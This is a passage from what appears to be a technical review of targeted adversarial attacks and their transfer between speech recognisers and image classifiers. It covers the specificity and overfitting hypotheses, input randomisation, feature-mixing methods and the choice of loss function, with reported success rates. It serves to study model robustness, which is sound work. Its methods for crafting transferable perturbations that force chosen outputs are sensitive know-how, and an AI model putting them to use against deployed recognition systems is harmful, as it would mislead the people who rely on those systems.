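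The experiments in the second, third and fourth rows vary how much of the output the target specifies, and all the results move in the expected direction. The fall to 4% for sequences is about what compounding would give. If each word of the target transfers independently with probability q, a target of n words transfers with probability qⁿ. For q = 0.42 and n = 4, that is 3.1%. By the same formula, a 15-word sentence would transfer only about 21% of the time even if each word had a 90% chance, so a modest loss per word can become a large loss for a sentence. This is only a rough guide, because words in real speech are not independent.

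The change from characters to a single label is informative because the possible answers are still the numbers one to nine. With character outputs, the recogniser has to choose the right character in frame after frame, and a few wrong frames can make the word wrong. A target is therefore harder to transfer when the model has to make many separate decisions to produce it.

The convolutional layer more than doubled the transfer rate while the vocabulary, the targets and the form of the output stayed the same, which is evidence that specificity isn't the whole explanation. With longer sequences or a larger vocabulary, the five copies also agreed with each other less often on clean recordings (86% and 87% respectively, compared with 92%). Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues consider that drop too small to explain why the larger vocabulary reduced transfer. The toy recogniser is very different from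 any system in use, so its percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for real systems.

### "Very targeted" images and "mildly targeted" speech

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj hypothesized that attacks generally transfer less well as their targets become more specific. They noted that image and speech attacks differ in how specific their targets are, and tried to make each kind more like the other.

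The image experiments used a "very targeted" attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers, in which the attacker chooses the top k classes and their order. With k = 3, the attacker might need the model to rank "ship" first, "frog" second and "truck" third for a picture of a cat. The attack sets up a probability distribution with the classes in that order and changes the image until the source model's output is close to it. As k rose, the attack's success rate fell much more on the destination model than on the source model, as the hypothesis predicts.

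Part of that fall comes from how success is scored. There are 10 possible answers for k = 1, 90 for k = 2 and 720 for k = 3, so the success rate from random guessing drops from 10% to 1.1% and then to 0.14%. The paper's main text and appendix also give different norms and sizes for the perturbation budget, so the direction of the result is more dependable than the exact rates.

For speech, the "mildly targeted" attack only had to make the transcript begin with the word "but". Olivier and his co-authors trained five small recognisers without self-supervised pretraining and tested every ordered pair. On average, 18% of the examples transferred, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points across the 20 pairs, compared with 0% for whole sentences on DeepSpeech. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the networks differ as well as the targets. "But" is also a common way to begin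 an English sentence, so the target is close to what a recogniser might output anyway, as well as short. Even so, the result is strong evidence that chosen outputs can transfer between ordinary speech recognisers.

### The same targets on pretrained networks

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, found that full-sentence targets transferred partially between versions of Wav2Vec2, although the hypothesis predicts that they should fail everywhere. Wav2Vec2 is a speech recogniser that learns in two stages. In the first, self-supervised pretraining, the network learns from recordings without transcripts by matching two of its own internal descriptions of the same sound. In the second, fine-tuning, it learns to transcribe from labelled speech.

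The table converts their average word error rates into the success measures above. "Base" and "Large" are sizes of Wav2Vec2, and the hours refer to the labelled speech used for fine-tuning.

| Source → destination | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder → full LSTM model with the same encoder | 100% | 14% |
| Transformer encoder → full LSTM model | 14% | 4% |
| LSTM encoder → full Transformer model | 34% | 0% |
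| Base, 960 hours → Base, 100 hours | 80% | 52% |
| Base, 100 hours → Base, 960 hours | 84% | 39% |
| Base, 960 hours → Large | 46% | 9% |
| Large → Base, 960 hours | 37% | 37% |

The LSTM and Transformer models in the first three rows learned only from labelled speech. In the first row, the source and destination models share most of their weights, and the untargeted attack ruins the transcript completely, yet very little of the target sentence transfers. The two Base models are also related, because both started from the same pretrained network. But Large and Base have different architectures and starting weights, and 37% of the target still transferred from Large to Base.

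The untargeted attack took 100 steps and the targeted one 5,000, so the equal figures in the last row don't mean that the gap had closed. A stronger untargeted attack would have scored higher, because a transcript that contains over a third of the target sentence must also have lost much of the original.

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj followed this up with a stronger attack, which kept dropout on in the source model, and used more kinds of pretrained network, including HuBERT, Data2Vec and WavLM. They limited the noise to a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, which makes the perturbation's overall magnitude about 3% of the recording's. Olivier and Raj put the threshold for imperceptible noise at roughly 30 to 40 decibels.

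| Destination models | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| With self-supervised pretraining | 100% | 20–81% |
| Without it | 63–91% | 6–8% |

The untargeted attack seriously degraded the output of both groups, but only the pretrained models reproduced much of the target. The 6% to 8% for the others may be partly coincidence, since two unrelated English sentences often share a word such as "the". A word-level rate of 81% also doesn't mean that 81% of the recordings produced the full target sentence.

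Pretrained networks also tend to be larger, newer and more accurate, any of which could affect transfer. To isolate the effect of pretraining, the researchers compared Wav2Vec2 networks that had the same design but different amounts of pretraining, including some trained from scratch on labelled speech alone. Each network served in turn as source and destination. Targeted examples transferred usefully only when both networks were pretrained. Because the networks trained from scratch made more transcription errors, the researchers also included pretrained networks that were given very little labelled data and were no more accurate than those trained from scratch.

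Pretraining alone did not ensure that targeted attacks transferred. In the ablation, which used a weaker attack than the main experiment, many pairs of pretrained networks had a word-level targeted success of 0. Networks with little fine-tuning were also poor sources of transferable examples. The first version of the paper calls self-supervision "the main cause" of the transfer. The version for a 2023 workshop, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*, calls it "a major cause", which fits the ablation better.

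Specificity therefore explains part of the gap. For a given pair of models, a nearer or shorter target transfers more often, in both images and speech. But targeted success still ranged from 6% to 81% across the models with and without pretraining, even though the target sentences were equally specific. How much a target's difficulty matters depends on what the two models have in common. Olivier and his co-authors suggest that pretraining leads networks to learn more of the same features, which would let a perturbation that produces a specific output in one network produce it in another. Their transfer rates fit that idea but don't test it directly.

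Later work offers only indirect checks. *DistriBlock* included two pretrained wav2vec networks, but one transcribes Mandarin and the other German, so its negative result is weak evidence about pretrained networks that share a language. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) found that untargeted perturbations made on one pretrained recogniser raised the word error rate of another from 2% to at most 19%, with Wav2Vec2 about twice as effective a source as HuBERT. The perturbations had no useful effect on recognisers that use a decoder to generate the transcript piece by piece. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), an untargeted attack that alters speech features instead of the raw waveform did transfer between the two types of recogniser. Examples made on Whisper-small, a decoder-based recogniser from OpenAI, gave Wav2Vec2 a word error rate of 42%.

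*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) reports a result that is harder for the specificity hypothesis to explain. It describes a short burst of sound that, placed before a recording, makes Whisper output nothing. An empty transcript is about the simplest target a speech attack could have, and the burst produced one for 93% to 94% of recordings on the model it was made for. However, it failed to transfer between the small and tiny versions of Whisper.

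## Experiments on overfitting to the source model

The burst of sound that silenced one version of Whisper failed on another, even though its target was as simple as possible. Something besides the target's difficulty must also block transfer, and overfitting is usually suggested. A model overfits when it fits quirks of its training data that do not recur in new data. Similarly, an attacker can fit a perturbation to quirks of the source model that other models do not share.

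Stated exactly, the hypothesis is that a targeted attack keeps lowering the source model's loss by moving the image in directions to which only the source model responds. Let J_S and J_D be the cross-entropy losses of the source and destination models for the target class. Leaving out the sign function, one small step moves the image by −η∇J_S. The source gradient splits into two parts:

∇J_S = c + s

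The part c lies along the destination model's gradient ∇J_D, and s is at right angles to it. To a first approximation, the step changes the two losses by

ΔJ_S ≈ −η(‖c‖² + ‖s‖²)
ΔJ_D ≈ −η c·∇J_D

The part s lowers the source loss but does not appear in the second line. If c shrinks to zero, the source loss can keep falling while the destination loss stops falling. The perturbation budget makes this worse, because a pixel value that has already moved by 16 for a source-only pattern cannot move further for a shared one. If the attack undoes shared changes to make room for source-only ones, c points against ∇J_D and the destination loss rises.

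So the two losses should diverge as the attack goes on, and extra steps alone should not improve transfer. Disturbing the source model or its input during the attack should improve it, provided that the directions that work only on the source model depend on fine details that the disturbance changes. Targeted attacks should benefit most if the directions that lead to a chosen class differ more between networks than those that lead away from the true one. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, regard such differences between gradients as the main difficulty of targeted transfer.

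### Momentum, smoothing and random resizing

Three standard additions to the iterative attack each change how it uses the gradient. Momentum keeps a running sum g, which starts at zero:

gₙ₊₁ = μ · gₙ + ∇ₓJ(xₙ, t) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₙ, t)‖₁
xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ − α · sign(gₙ₊₁) )

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its entries' absolute values puts every step on the same scale, and the decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier steps keep.

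Gradient smoothing, which papers call the translation-invariant attack, blurs the gradient with a small kernel W before taking the sign:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ − α · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓJ(xₙ, t)) )

Blurring the gradient is a shortcut for averaging the gradients from many shifted copies of an image. If a network responds in much the same way to an image and to a copy shifted by a few pixels, the gradient for the shifted copy is roughly a shifted version of the original gradient. Averaging many shifted gradients is then the same as convolving the original gradient with a kernel.

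Random resizing and padding, or "diverse inputs", changes the image before the source model processes it:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(T(xₙ), t)) )

At every step, T has a set probability of resizing the image by a new random amount and padding it. Over many steps, the attack therefore lowers something close to the average loss over all the altered copies. A pattern that works only at one exact size and position does little to lower that average.

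Zhao and colleagues tested the three additions separately and together, using cross-entropy and up to 300 steps. Random resizing and padding alone produced substantial targeted transfer. Momentum and smoothing each barely improved on the plain attack when used alone. All three together worked best. They argue that random resizing varies from step to step, which makes the gradient towards the target class less specific to the source model, whereas the smoothing kernel stays fixed. Momentum helps an attack escape poor local minima, but it still finds minima of the source model's loss alone.

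Other results support the view that more steps are not enough for targeted transfer without randomisation. Liu and colleagues ran 100 steps without it, and their examples reached the target class on the source network but almost never on another. In Sharma and colleagues' contest tests, a thousand steps gave high targeted transfer to NASNet with random resizing and padding, but almost none with momentum alone.

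The same contest tests give less support to the conclusion about smoothing, since smoothing reached 29.6% on NASNet after only ten steps. Sharma and colleagues attacked five networks at once and allowed twice the usual perturbation, so smoothing may need one of those advantages to help much.

Randomisation also improves the transfer of untargeted attacks. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) ran ten-step untargeted attacks from ResNet-50. Against DenseNet-121, attacks using momentum alone caused errors on 84.4% of images, which left little room for improvement, and random resizing and padding raised the rate to 97.0%. Against ConViT, which has a very different, transformer-based design, momentum alone caused errors on only 13.7% of images, and randomly changing the image's perspective raised the rate to 49.3%.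 Overfitting therefore affects untargeted attacks too, but it does less harm when the attacked network is similar to the source, because enough of the perturbation still transfers to cause some error.

The kind of disturbance also matters. On the same pair of networks, Liang, Cao and Xiao got 41.3% with random affine changes, such as rotation and shearing, but 37.5% and 23.0% with two kinds of flexible warping, which distort the image more freely. If preventing the attack from fitting one network were all that mattered, the freer distortions should have done at least as well. They suggest that warping disrupts the useful part of the gradient as well as the part specific to the source network.

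### Disturbing the inside of the source model

In the speech experiments in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj left dropout on in the source recogniser during the attack. Dropout sets a random share of a network's activations to zero, typically a tenth, and engineers normally use it only in training. Leaving it on meant that each gradient came from a slightly different version of the network. The researchers then plotted the loss for the target sentence on the source model, a large Wav2Vec2, and on two destination models, one with self-supervised pretraining and one without.

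Without dropout, the source loss fell much faster but the losses on the destination models were considerably worse, as the hypothesis predicts. The plots cover a single recording, and the comparison includes no success rates. Even with dropout, the loss stayed much higher on the destination model without pretraining than on the pretrained one. Dropout randomly varies the source model, but it can't add features that the model never learned.

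In their main attack, the researchers used another remedy from ordinary training, a validation set. They ran the attack for 10,000 steps on two source models together and kept the perturbation from the step with the lowest target loss on a third recogniser, Data2Vec. This helps only if the last step on the source models is not reliably the best one for other models.

For images, Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, disturbed the network with material from unaltered pictures. Their method, Clean Feature Mixup, first passes a batch of clean images through the source model and stores the activations of its deeper layers. During the attack, it picks layers at random and blends the stored activations into the current ones:

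f′ = (1 − a) ⊙ f + a ⊙ f_clean

Here f is the current activations of a layer, f_clean is the stored activations from a randomly chosen image in the batch, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The vector a contains a random mixing ratio for each of the layer's channels, or feature maps.

The blend pulls the model back towards the true class if f_clean comes from the image under attack, and usually towards some third class if f_clean comes from another image. A perturbation that depends on a few features of the source model often fails under this interference, so the attack has to find a wider range of features that lead to the target. Byun and colleagues argue that a wider range is more likely to include some features that the destination model responds to.

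*Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) later tested feature mixing on targeted examples made with ResNet-50. Their average transfer rate to four other networks was 60.9%, up from 38.6% for the logit loss with all three standard additions. On Inception v3, the hardest of the four, the rate rose from 9.1% to 41.4%. Extra computation is unlikely to explain the gains, since feature mixing adds only one forward pass for the whole attack and a little arithmetic at each step.

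When Zeng and colleagues assigned every image its least likely class, mixing raised the average success rate from 25.8% to 47.9% with ResNet-50 as the source model. This gain of about 22 percentage points matched the gain for random targets, so the 13-point difference between the two kinds of target remained. Results from the other source models were less regular, but these figures suggest that overfitting and the difficulty of the target are partly separate obstacles.

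Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, objected that clean features are random and make no particular effort to defeat the attack. They added a disturbance Δz to the activations of the source model F and let the two compete:

min over x′, max over Δz, of J( F(x′; Δz), t )

The attack changes the image x′ to lower the target loss and changes Δz to raise it. Because solving the inner problem from scratch at every step would be slow, the method keeps Δz from the previous step and updates it once, in a few randomly chosen layers, using the same backward pass that gives the image's gradient. It limits Δz to a fixed fraction of the activations' size and then mixes in clean features as before.

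This method applies the overfitting hypothesis almost literally, because the disturbance targets whatever the perturbation currently depends on inside the source model. Liang, Dai and colleagues report a higher average success rate across 14 destination models than with plain feature mixing. They also found that badly chosen disturbances can weaken the attack, which agrees with the results for flexible warping.

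### Spreading the target across the image

Wei and colleagues began with the observation that perturbations that transfer between networks also tend to work on other images. They added each image's perturbation to all the other images and counted how many of the results the source model, DenseNet-121, assigned to the target class. Every perturbation made with the three standard additions to the attack worked on more images than its counterpart from the plain attack.

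Their self-universality attack encourages this property without using other images. At each step it cuts out a random crop covering a tenth of the picture, enlarges the crop to full size and adds the same perturbation δ to both. It then lowers

J(x + δ, t) + J(crop(x) + δ, t) − λ · sim

where sim is the cosine similarity between the source model's intermediate activations for the two altered pictures. The perturbation has to produce the target class, and similar internal features, over two quite different backgrounds.

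With cross-entropy and 300 steps, this method raised the targeted transfer rate from 18.4% to 39.4%, with DenseNet-121 as the source and ResNet-50 as the target. After 20 steps, however, it reached only 2.6%, while the ordinary attack reached 12.9%. Averaged over four source models, the rate was 9.8% without crops, 10.9% with crops alone, and 15.6% with crops and the similarity term. Most of the gain came from making the features agree rather than from the extra view of the image.

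Part of the method's gain may be unrelated to overfitting. With cross-entropy, the gradient vanishes late in the attack, and adding self-universality also prevented this. With the logit loss, which doesn't have this problem, the rate for the same pair rose only from 43.7% to 50.2%.

Zeng and colleagues instead started with Grad-CAM, a method that maps the image regions that contribute most to a network's score for a given class. For untargeted attacks, the important regions are those that support the true class, and these tend to overlap between networks. The regions that support a target class differ much more. For example, a perturbation might add evidence for "marmoset" at the bottom of the picture, while the destination model's score for "marmoset" depends mainly on the lower right.

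The everywhere attack therefore optimizes for the target class in many parts of the image. At each step it divides the image into a 4 × 4 grid and picks nine of the 16 blocks at random. It makes nine new images, each of which keeps one of these blocks in its original position and fills the rest with the dataset's average colour. It then attacks these nine images and the whole image together, with the same target class.

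The table gives targeted transfer rates, in percent, after 200 steps with a budget of 16 and randomly assigned targets. Each cell shows the average over four destination models, first without the everywhere scheme and then with it. All the attacks include momentum, smoothing and random resizing.

| Attack | From ResNet-50 | From DenseNet-121 | From VGG-16 | From Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
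| Cross-entropy | 21.1 / 36.8 | 8.7 / 30.5 | 0.2 / 10.2 | 1.5 / 6.0 |
| Logit loss | 38.6 / 49.7 | 24.2 / 38.5 | 7.7 / 15.2 | 2.1 / 8.4 |
| Self-universality | 42.2 / 50.7 | 28.8 / 39.8 | 9.6 / 16.0 | 3.0 / 7.8 |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 60.9 / 69.8 | 51.6 / 61.4 | 17.7 / 26.1 | 12.7 / 26.8 |

The everywhere scheme helped in every cell, but it processes ten images per step instead of one, so the comparison uses equal numbers of steps but not equal computation. The standard additions can fall far short with some source models. In the first row, cross-entropy with random resizing reached the target on only 0.2% of images with VGG-16 as the source model. Even the best combination in the table reached only 26.1% from VGG-16 and 26.8% from Inception v3, against 69.8% from ResNet-50, so the choice of source model still mattered a great deal.

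To check their explanation, Zeng and colleagues measured the fraction of the destination model's important region that the source model's important region covered. With VGG-16 as the source and ResNet-50 as the destination, coverage rose from 0.378 to 0.645. This measure favors the everywhere attack because it divides the overlap by the area of the destination model's region alone. A source region that covered the whole picture would score 1 wherever the destination model's region was.

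### Less overfitting or more of the target class

A simpler explanation for the gains may be that these attacks put more of the target class into the image. The class is visible in some of the perturbations. When Zeng and colleagues used a slightly robust source model to compute perturbations meant to work on any image, the ordinary attack for "chickadee" produced one large bird and the everywhere attack produced at least four small ones. Zhao and colleagues saw traces of the target object when they removed the limit on perturbation size. They suggest that such patterns transfer because different models, and people, rely on them.

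The self-universality results also support an explanation based on content. A perturbation that works on hundreds of unrelated pictures can't depend much on what is in any one of them. Consistent with this, crops from the centre of the picture, where the original object usually is, gave almost the same transfer rate to ResNet-50 as crops from the corners (33.0% and 33.6%).

But the source model's confidence is a poor measure of how much target content an image holds. In the speech experiment, the attack without dropout succeeded on the source model sooner but did worse on other models. If "content" means patterns that other networks also recognise, then adding content and reducing overfitting are largely the same thing. In the notation above, both make c larger relative to s.

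The two accounts differ on what should happen when an attacker adds only randomness or only target patterns. Clean Feature Mixup is the best evidence that disturbance helps by itself. It inserts features of the true class and of unrelated classes, which work against the target, and it produced the largest gains over the logit loss in the table. But it could also have worked by making the attack draw a stronger target pattern, which would survive more interference.

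Zeng and colleagues also tested the everywhere attack with a 3 × 3 grid, still using nine blocks per step. This planted the target in every part of the picture at every step, so the choice of blocks was no longer random. Transfer was worse than with finer grids, which all performed about equally well, and they attribute this to the lack of randomness. The larger blocks may also have hurt transfer, but the result suggests that covering the picture with the target is not the whole reason the attack works.

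Randomness alone is not enough to improve transfer. When Wei and colleagues replaced the crops with random noise, transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 fell to 3.1%, below the 18.4% for the attack with no second picture. A cleaner test would compare the transfer of perturbations made with and without randomisation, matched for how clearly people can recognise the target in them.

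## Experiments on the number of iterations and the loss function

Sharma and colleagues found in their contest tests that random resizing and padding helps a targeted attack only if the attack runs for long enough. Zhao and colleagues point out that earlier studies of targeted transfer, like those of untargeted transfer, typically stopped after 20 or fewer gradient steps on the source model. When they ran both kinds of attack for 300 steps, the untargeted transfer rate levelled off early, while the targeted rate kept rising well past step 20.

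*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) found that, with ResNet-50 as the source model, taking more steps in an untargeted attack raised the transfer rate until it reached a plateau. Many researchers had taken only as many steps as a pixel value needs to reach the perturbation limit, because they believed that longer attacks overfit to the source model. The paper attributes the poor transfer of short iterative attacks partly to their changing the image less overall than a single large step does.

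### Twenty steps and three hundred

Zhao and colleagues compared the same three losses, with the same images and perturbation budget, as in their test of target rank, but used the 2017 competition's preassigned target classes. All the attacks included momentum, gradient smoothing and random resizing. Each cell gives the targeted transfer rate, in percent, after 20, 100 and 300 steps.

| Source → destination | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit loss |
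|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 26.7 / 53.0 / 54.7 | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1 | 2.9 / 6.0 / 5.9 | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4 | 10.1 / 14.7 / 14.7 | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7 |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.7 | 3.6 / 11.7 / 13.2 |
| VGG-16 → Inception v3 | 0 / 0.1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.7 / 0.9 |
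| Inception v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.8 / 2.5 / 2.9 | 0.8 / 3.1 / 3.3 | 1.2 / 2.8 / 5.3 |

On the first pair, cross-entropy and the logit loss differ by less than three percentage points after 20 steps but by 30 points after 300. Researchers who stopped at 20 steps would have had little reason to replace cross-entropy. In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) reran the first row's comparison five times with the same code and got similar results after 300 steps, averaging 42.7% for cross-entropy and 71.8% for the logit loss.

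The perturbation limit stays at 16 regardless of the number of steps. Each step moves a pixel value by 2, so eight steps in one direction already reach the limit. Later steps mostly change the pattern of the perturbation within that limit. Running 300 steps took only about three seconds per image on one graphics card.

Longer attacks help much less on the difficult pairs. Even with the logit loss, the rate from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 reaches only 9.4%, and the rates from VGG-16 range from 0.9% to 13.2%. The attack from Inception v3 to DenseNet-121 had probably not finished, because its rate nearly doubled between steps 100 and 300.

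Using too few iterations can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In ensemble tests where the attacked network shared its design with some of the source networks, Po+Trip succeeded 56.8% of the time on average after 20 iterations, compared with 51.6% for cross-entropy. After 100 iterations, cross-entropy had the higher average, at 87.7% compared with 84.4%.

These differences cannot be predicted from success on the source model. Attacks using cross-entropy and the logit loss succeeded equally well on the source, but the logit loss moved the target class much higher in the destination model's ranking.

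### The gradient of the cross-entropy

The usual explanation for the logit loss's advantage starts from the gradient of the cross-entropy. For a target class t, the loss is

J(x, t) = −log p_t(x) = −z_t + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Differentiating with respect to the image gives

∇ₓJ = −∇z_t + Σⱼ pⱼ ∇zⱼ

where ∇zⱼ is the gradient of class j's logit with respect to the image. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) derives this form, and *S4ST* (2024), a paper on scaling images during targeted attacks, gives an equivalent one. Collecting the two terms that contain ∇z_t leaves

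∇ₓJ = −(1 − p_t) · ( ∇z_t − Σᵢ wᵢ ∇zᵢ ), with wᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − p_t)

The second sum runs over all classes except the target. The weights wᵢ are positive and add up to one, so the sum is a weighted average of these classes' gradients, and the most probable classes get the most weight. The weights depend only on these classes' logits, because the target's logit cancels out.

For the logit loss, L = −z_t, the gradient is simply −∇z_t.

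Suppose again that an attacker is pushing a photograph of a tabby cat towards "school bus", that "Egyptian cat" is the only other serious rival, and that its logit is one below that of "tabby cat". The weights are then 0.73 for "tabby cat" and 0.27 for "Egyptian cat". When the source model gives "school bus" a probability of 0.5, the cross-entropy gradient is

−0.5 · ( ∇z_bus − 0.73 ∇z_tabby − 0.27 ∇z_Egyptian )

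When the probability reaches 0.999, it is

−0.001 · ( ∇z_bus − 0.73 ∇z_tabby − 0.27 ∇z_Egyptian )

If the logit gradients have not changed, the second gradient is 500 times smaller than the first and points in the same direction.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the weak results with cross-entropy to this shrinkage, which the logit loss avoids. Their plots show the cross-entropy loss quickly falling to nearly zero while the logit loss keeps improving. *S4ST* gives the same explanation, as does *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025), a paper on aerial and satellite images.

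### Why a small gradient need not stop the attack

The iterative attack uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient. Multiplying the gradient by 0.5 or 0.001 changes no signs, so the image moves by the same step. The standard momentum formula normalizes the gradient, which cancels the factor (1 − p_t). Smoothing a scaled gradient gives the smoothed gradient scaled by the same factor. In exact arithmetic, a single-source attack with momentum and smoothing therefore cannot slow down merely because p_t is close to 1, and the losses can differ only in the direction of their gradients.

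This is deduced from the update formulas, not from an experiment. Zhang and colleagues make the central point when analyzing untargeted attacks: only the direction matters after the sign function is applied. Weng and colleagues also observe that the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, but they keep the vanishing gradient as part of their explanation.

The factor can still matter in three situations:

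- **Several losses added together.** In an ensemble attack that adds the losses of its source models, each model has its own p_t, so the models that already predict the target contribute less to the total. The self-universality attack adds a term that rewards similar internal features. Wei and colleagues think that this term did less for the logit loss because the logit loss can grow without limit while the similarity cannot.
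- **Momentum without the division.** If a program adds up raw gradients, the large early ones dominate the total and the attack keeps repeating its early direction.
- **Limited numerical precision.** A computer that stores p_t as exactly 1 loses the term that raises the target's logit.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) identify rounding and underflow, in which a number becomes too small to store, as reasons cross-entropy attacks can fail and make a model look more robust than it is. They attack models directly and do not measure transfer.

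Their error bounds still allow a rough check. Weng and colleagues give 10 as a typical logit margin at which a cross-entropy attack stops progressing. With only one competing class, that margin leaves 1 − p_t at about 0.00005. Yu and colleagues put the largest rounding error at about 0.0000001 for 32-bit numbers, which is far too small to matter here, and at about 0.001 for 16-bit numbers, which is large enough to obscure the gradient. Limited precision is therefore unlikely to be the explanation for a typical image if the attack used 32-bit arithmetic, though it could affect images with much larger margins.

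The two losses push the image in different directions. The logit loss only works to raise the target class's logit, while cross-entropy also lowers the logits of the strongest rival classes, which depend on the source model and the original image. Zhao and colleagues found that cross-entropy did best when the target was the second-ranked class, which is consistent with this explanation.

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this. They started from a plain grey image, computed one perturbation for each target class, and added each one to all 1,000 test images. Perturbations made with the logit loss caused VGG-16 to predict the target class 65.9% of the time, compared with 20.1% for cross-entropy. Because the same perturbation is added to every image, lowering the scores of the classes that compete with the target on any particular image can help only a little.

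### The Poincaré-plus-triplet loss

Before the logit loss became popular, Maosen Li and co-workers proposed Po+Trip in 2020 as a remedy for the vanishing gradient. The first part scales the source model's logits to a vector u and measures its distance from a vector v that represents the target class. The vector v has an entry just below 1 for the target and 0 for every other class. The distance comes from the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic geometry in which distances grow rapidly near the edge:

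d(u, v) = arccosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) )

Because v lies almost on the edge, 1 − ‖v‖² is tiny, and 1 − ‖u‖² shrinks as u approaches v. The gradient therefore grows as the attack nears its target, whereas with cross-entropy it shrinks.

The second part is a triplet loss, which compares the logits' distance from the target class t with their distance from the true class y:

max( D(t) − D(y) + γ, 0 )

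Here D is one minus the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the logits and the vector for the class. The term stays positive until the logits are closer to the target than to the true class by at least γ.

Po+Trip transferred more often than cross-entropy from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 (54.7% against 42.6%) but less often in the reverse direction (14.7% against 19.4%). In some ensemble tests with no shared architectures, it did worst of the three losses. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its growing gradient makes the steps too large, so the attack overshoots. But a sign step has a fixed length whatever the gradient's size, so this explanation has the same problem as the one based on vanishing gradients. In an ensemble that adds separate losses, a growing gradient could instead reduce transfer by giving the most weight to the source models that the attack has already fooled.

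Po+Trip's results were better without a limit on the perturbation. When Zhao and colleagues started from random noise, Po+Trip made DenseNet-121 output the target for 88.1% of images, compared with 84.1% for the logit loss and 69.3% for cross-entropy. On VGG-16, the logit loss did better, at 74.2% compared with 67.8% for Po+Trip.

### The Carlini and Wagner margin loss

The loss that Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2017 works on the logit margin directly:

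L = max( maxᵢ zᵢ − z_t, −κ )

The inner maximum is taken over all classes except the target. The attack lowers L by widening the target's lead over the highest-scoring of them, until that lead reaches the confidence parameter κ. Beyond that point the loss is constant, so the gradient and its sign are both exactly zero.

Below that limit, the gradient is −(∇z_t − ∇z_r), where r is the strongest rival class. The loss therefore subtracts the full gradient of one rival rather than an average over rivals, as cross-entropy does.

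Zhao and colleagues report in their May 2021 preprint that the margin loss did 20% worse on average than the logit loss with ResNet-50 as the source model. The final version replaces that figure with tests of the margin loss at several values of κ, and the logit loss did much better than all of them. Raising κ helped up to a point, and removing κ altogether worked about as well as the best settings. Zhao and colleagues suggest that suppressing other classes is unnecessary and interferes with raising the target's logit.

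### Dividing the logits before the softmax

Weng and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that an attack should keep widening the margin. They followed the logits of 50 adversarial images during attacks on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target's lead over the other leading classes grew for the first few steps and then stopped, after which all the leading logits fell together. Po+Trip showed a similar pattern. With the logit loss, the lead kept growing, although the logits of other classes also rose. Weng and colleagues then tried three ways of rescaling, or calibrating, the logits.

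Temperature calibration divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax. The attack still lowers the cross-entropy, but it needs a logit margin T times as large to reach the same probability.

**Margin calibration** divides the logits by the current gap between the two highest ones. Once the target class has the highest logit, its rescaled lead over the runner-up is always 1, so its probability cannot exceed 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The gap acts like a temperature that rises as the attack succeeds. Yu and colleagues study the same scaling, which an earlier paper introduced to reduce rounding errors.

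**Angle calibration** replaces the cross-entropy loss with the cosine of an angle. A classifier's last layer computes the logit for class i as z_i = W_i · φ + b_i, where φ is the representation (the activations of the penultimate layer), and W_i and b_i are the weights and bias for that class. The attack maximises the cosine of the angle between φ and W_t, the weights for the target class t, so the lengths of the two vectors don't affect the loss.

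The table gives targeted transfer rates, in percent, after 300 steps. Cross-entropy without calibration is the same as T = 1.

| Loss | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 → DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 19.5 | 6.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 42.7 | 18.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 67.7 | 36.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
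| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8 | 47.5 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 77.0 | 49.3 | 11.7 | 2.7 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 74.3 | 46.2 | 13.8 | 3.1 |
| Logit loss | 71.8 | 43.5 | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| Margin calibration | 76.5 | 47.2 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| Angle calibration | 77.2 | 47.8 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| T = 5 and angle together | 82.4 | 61.9 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

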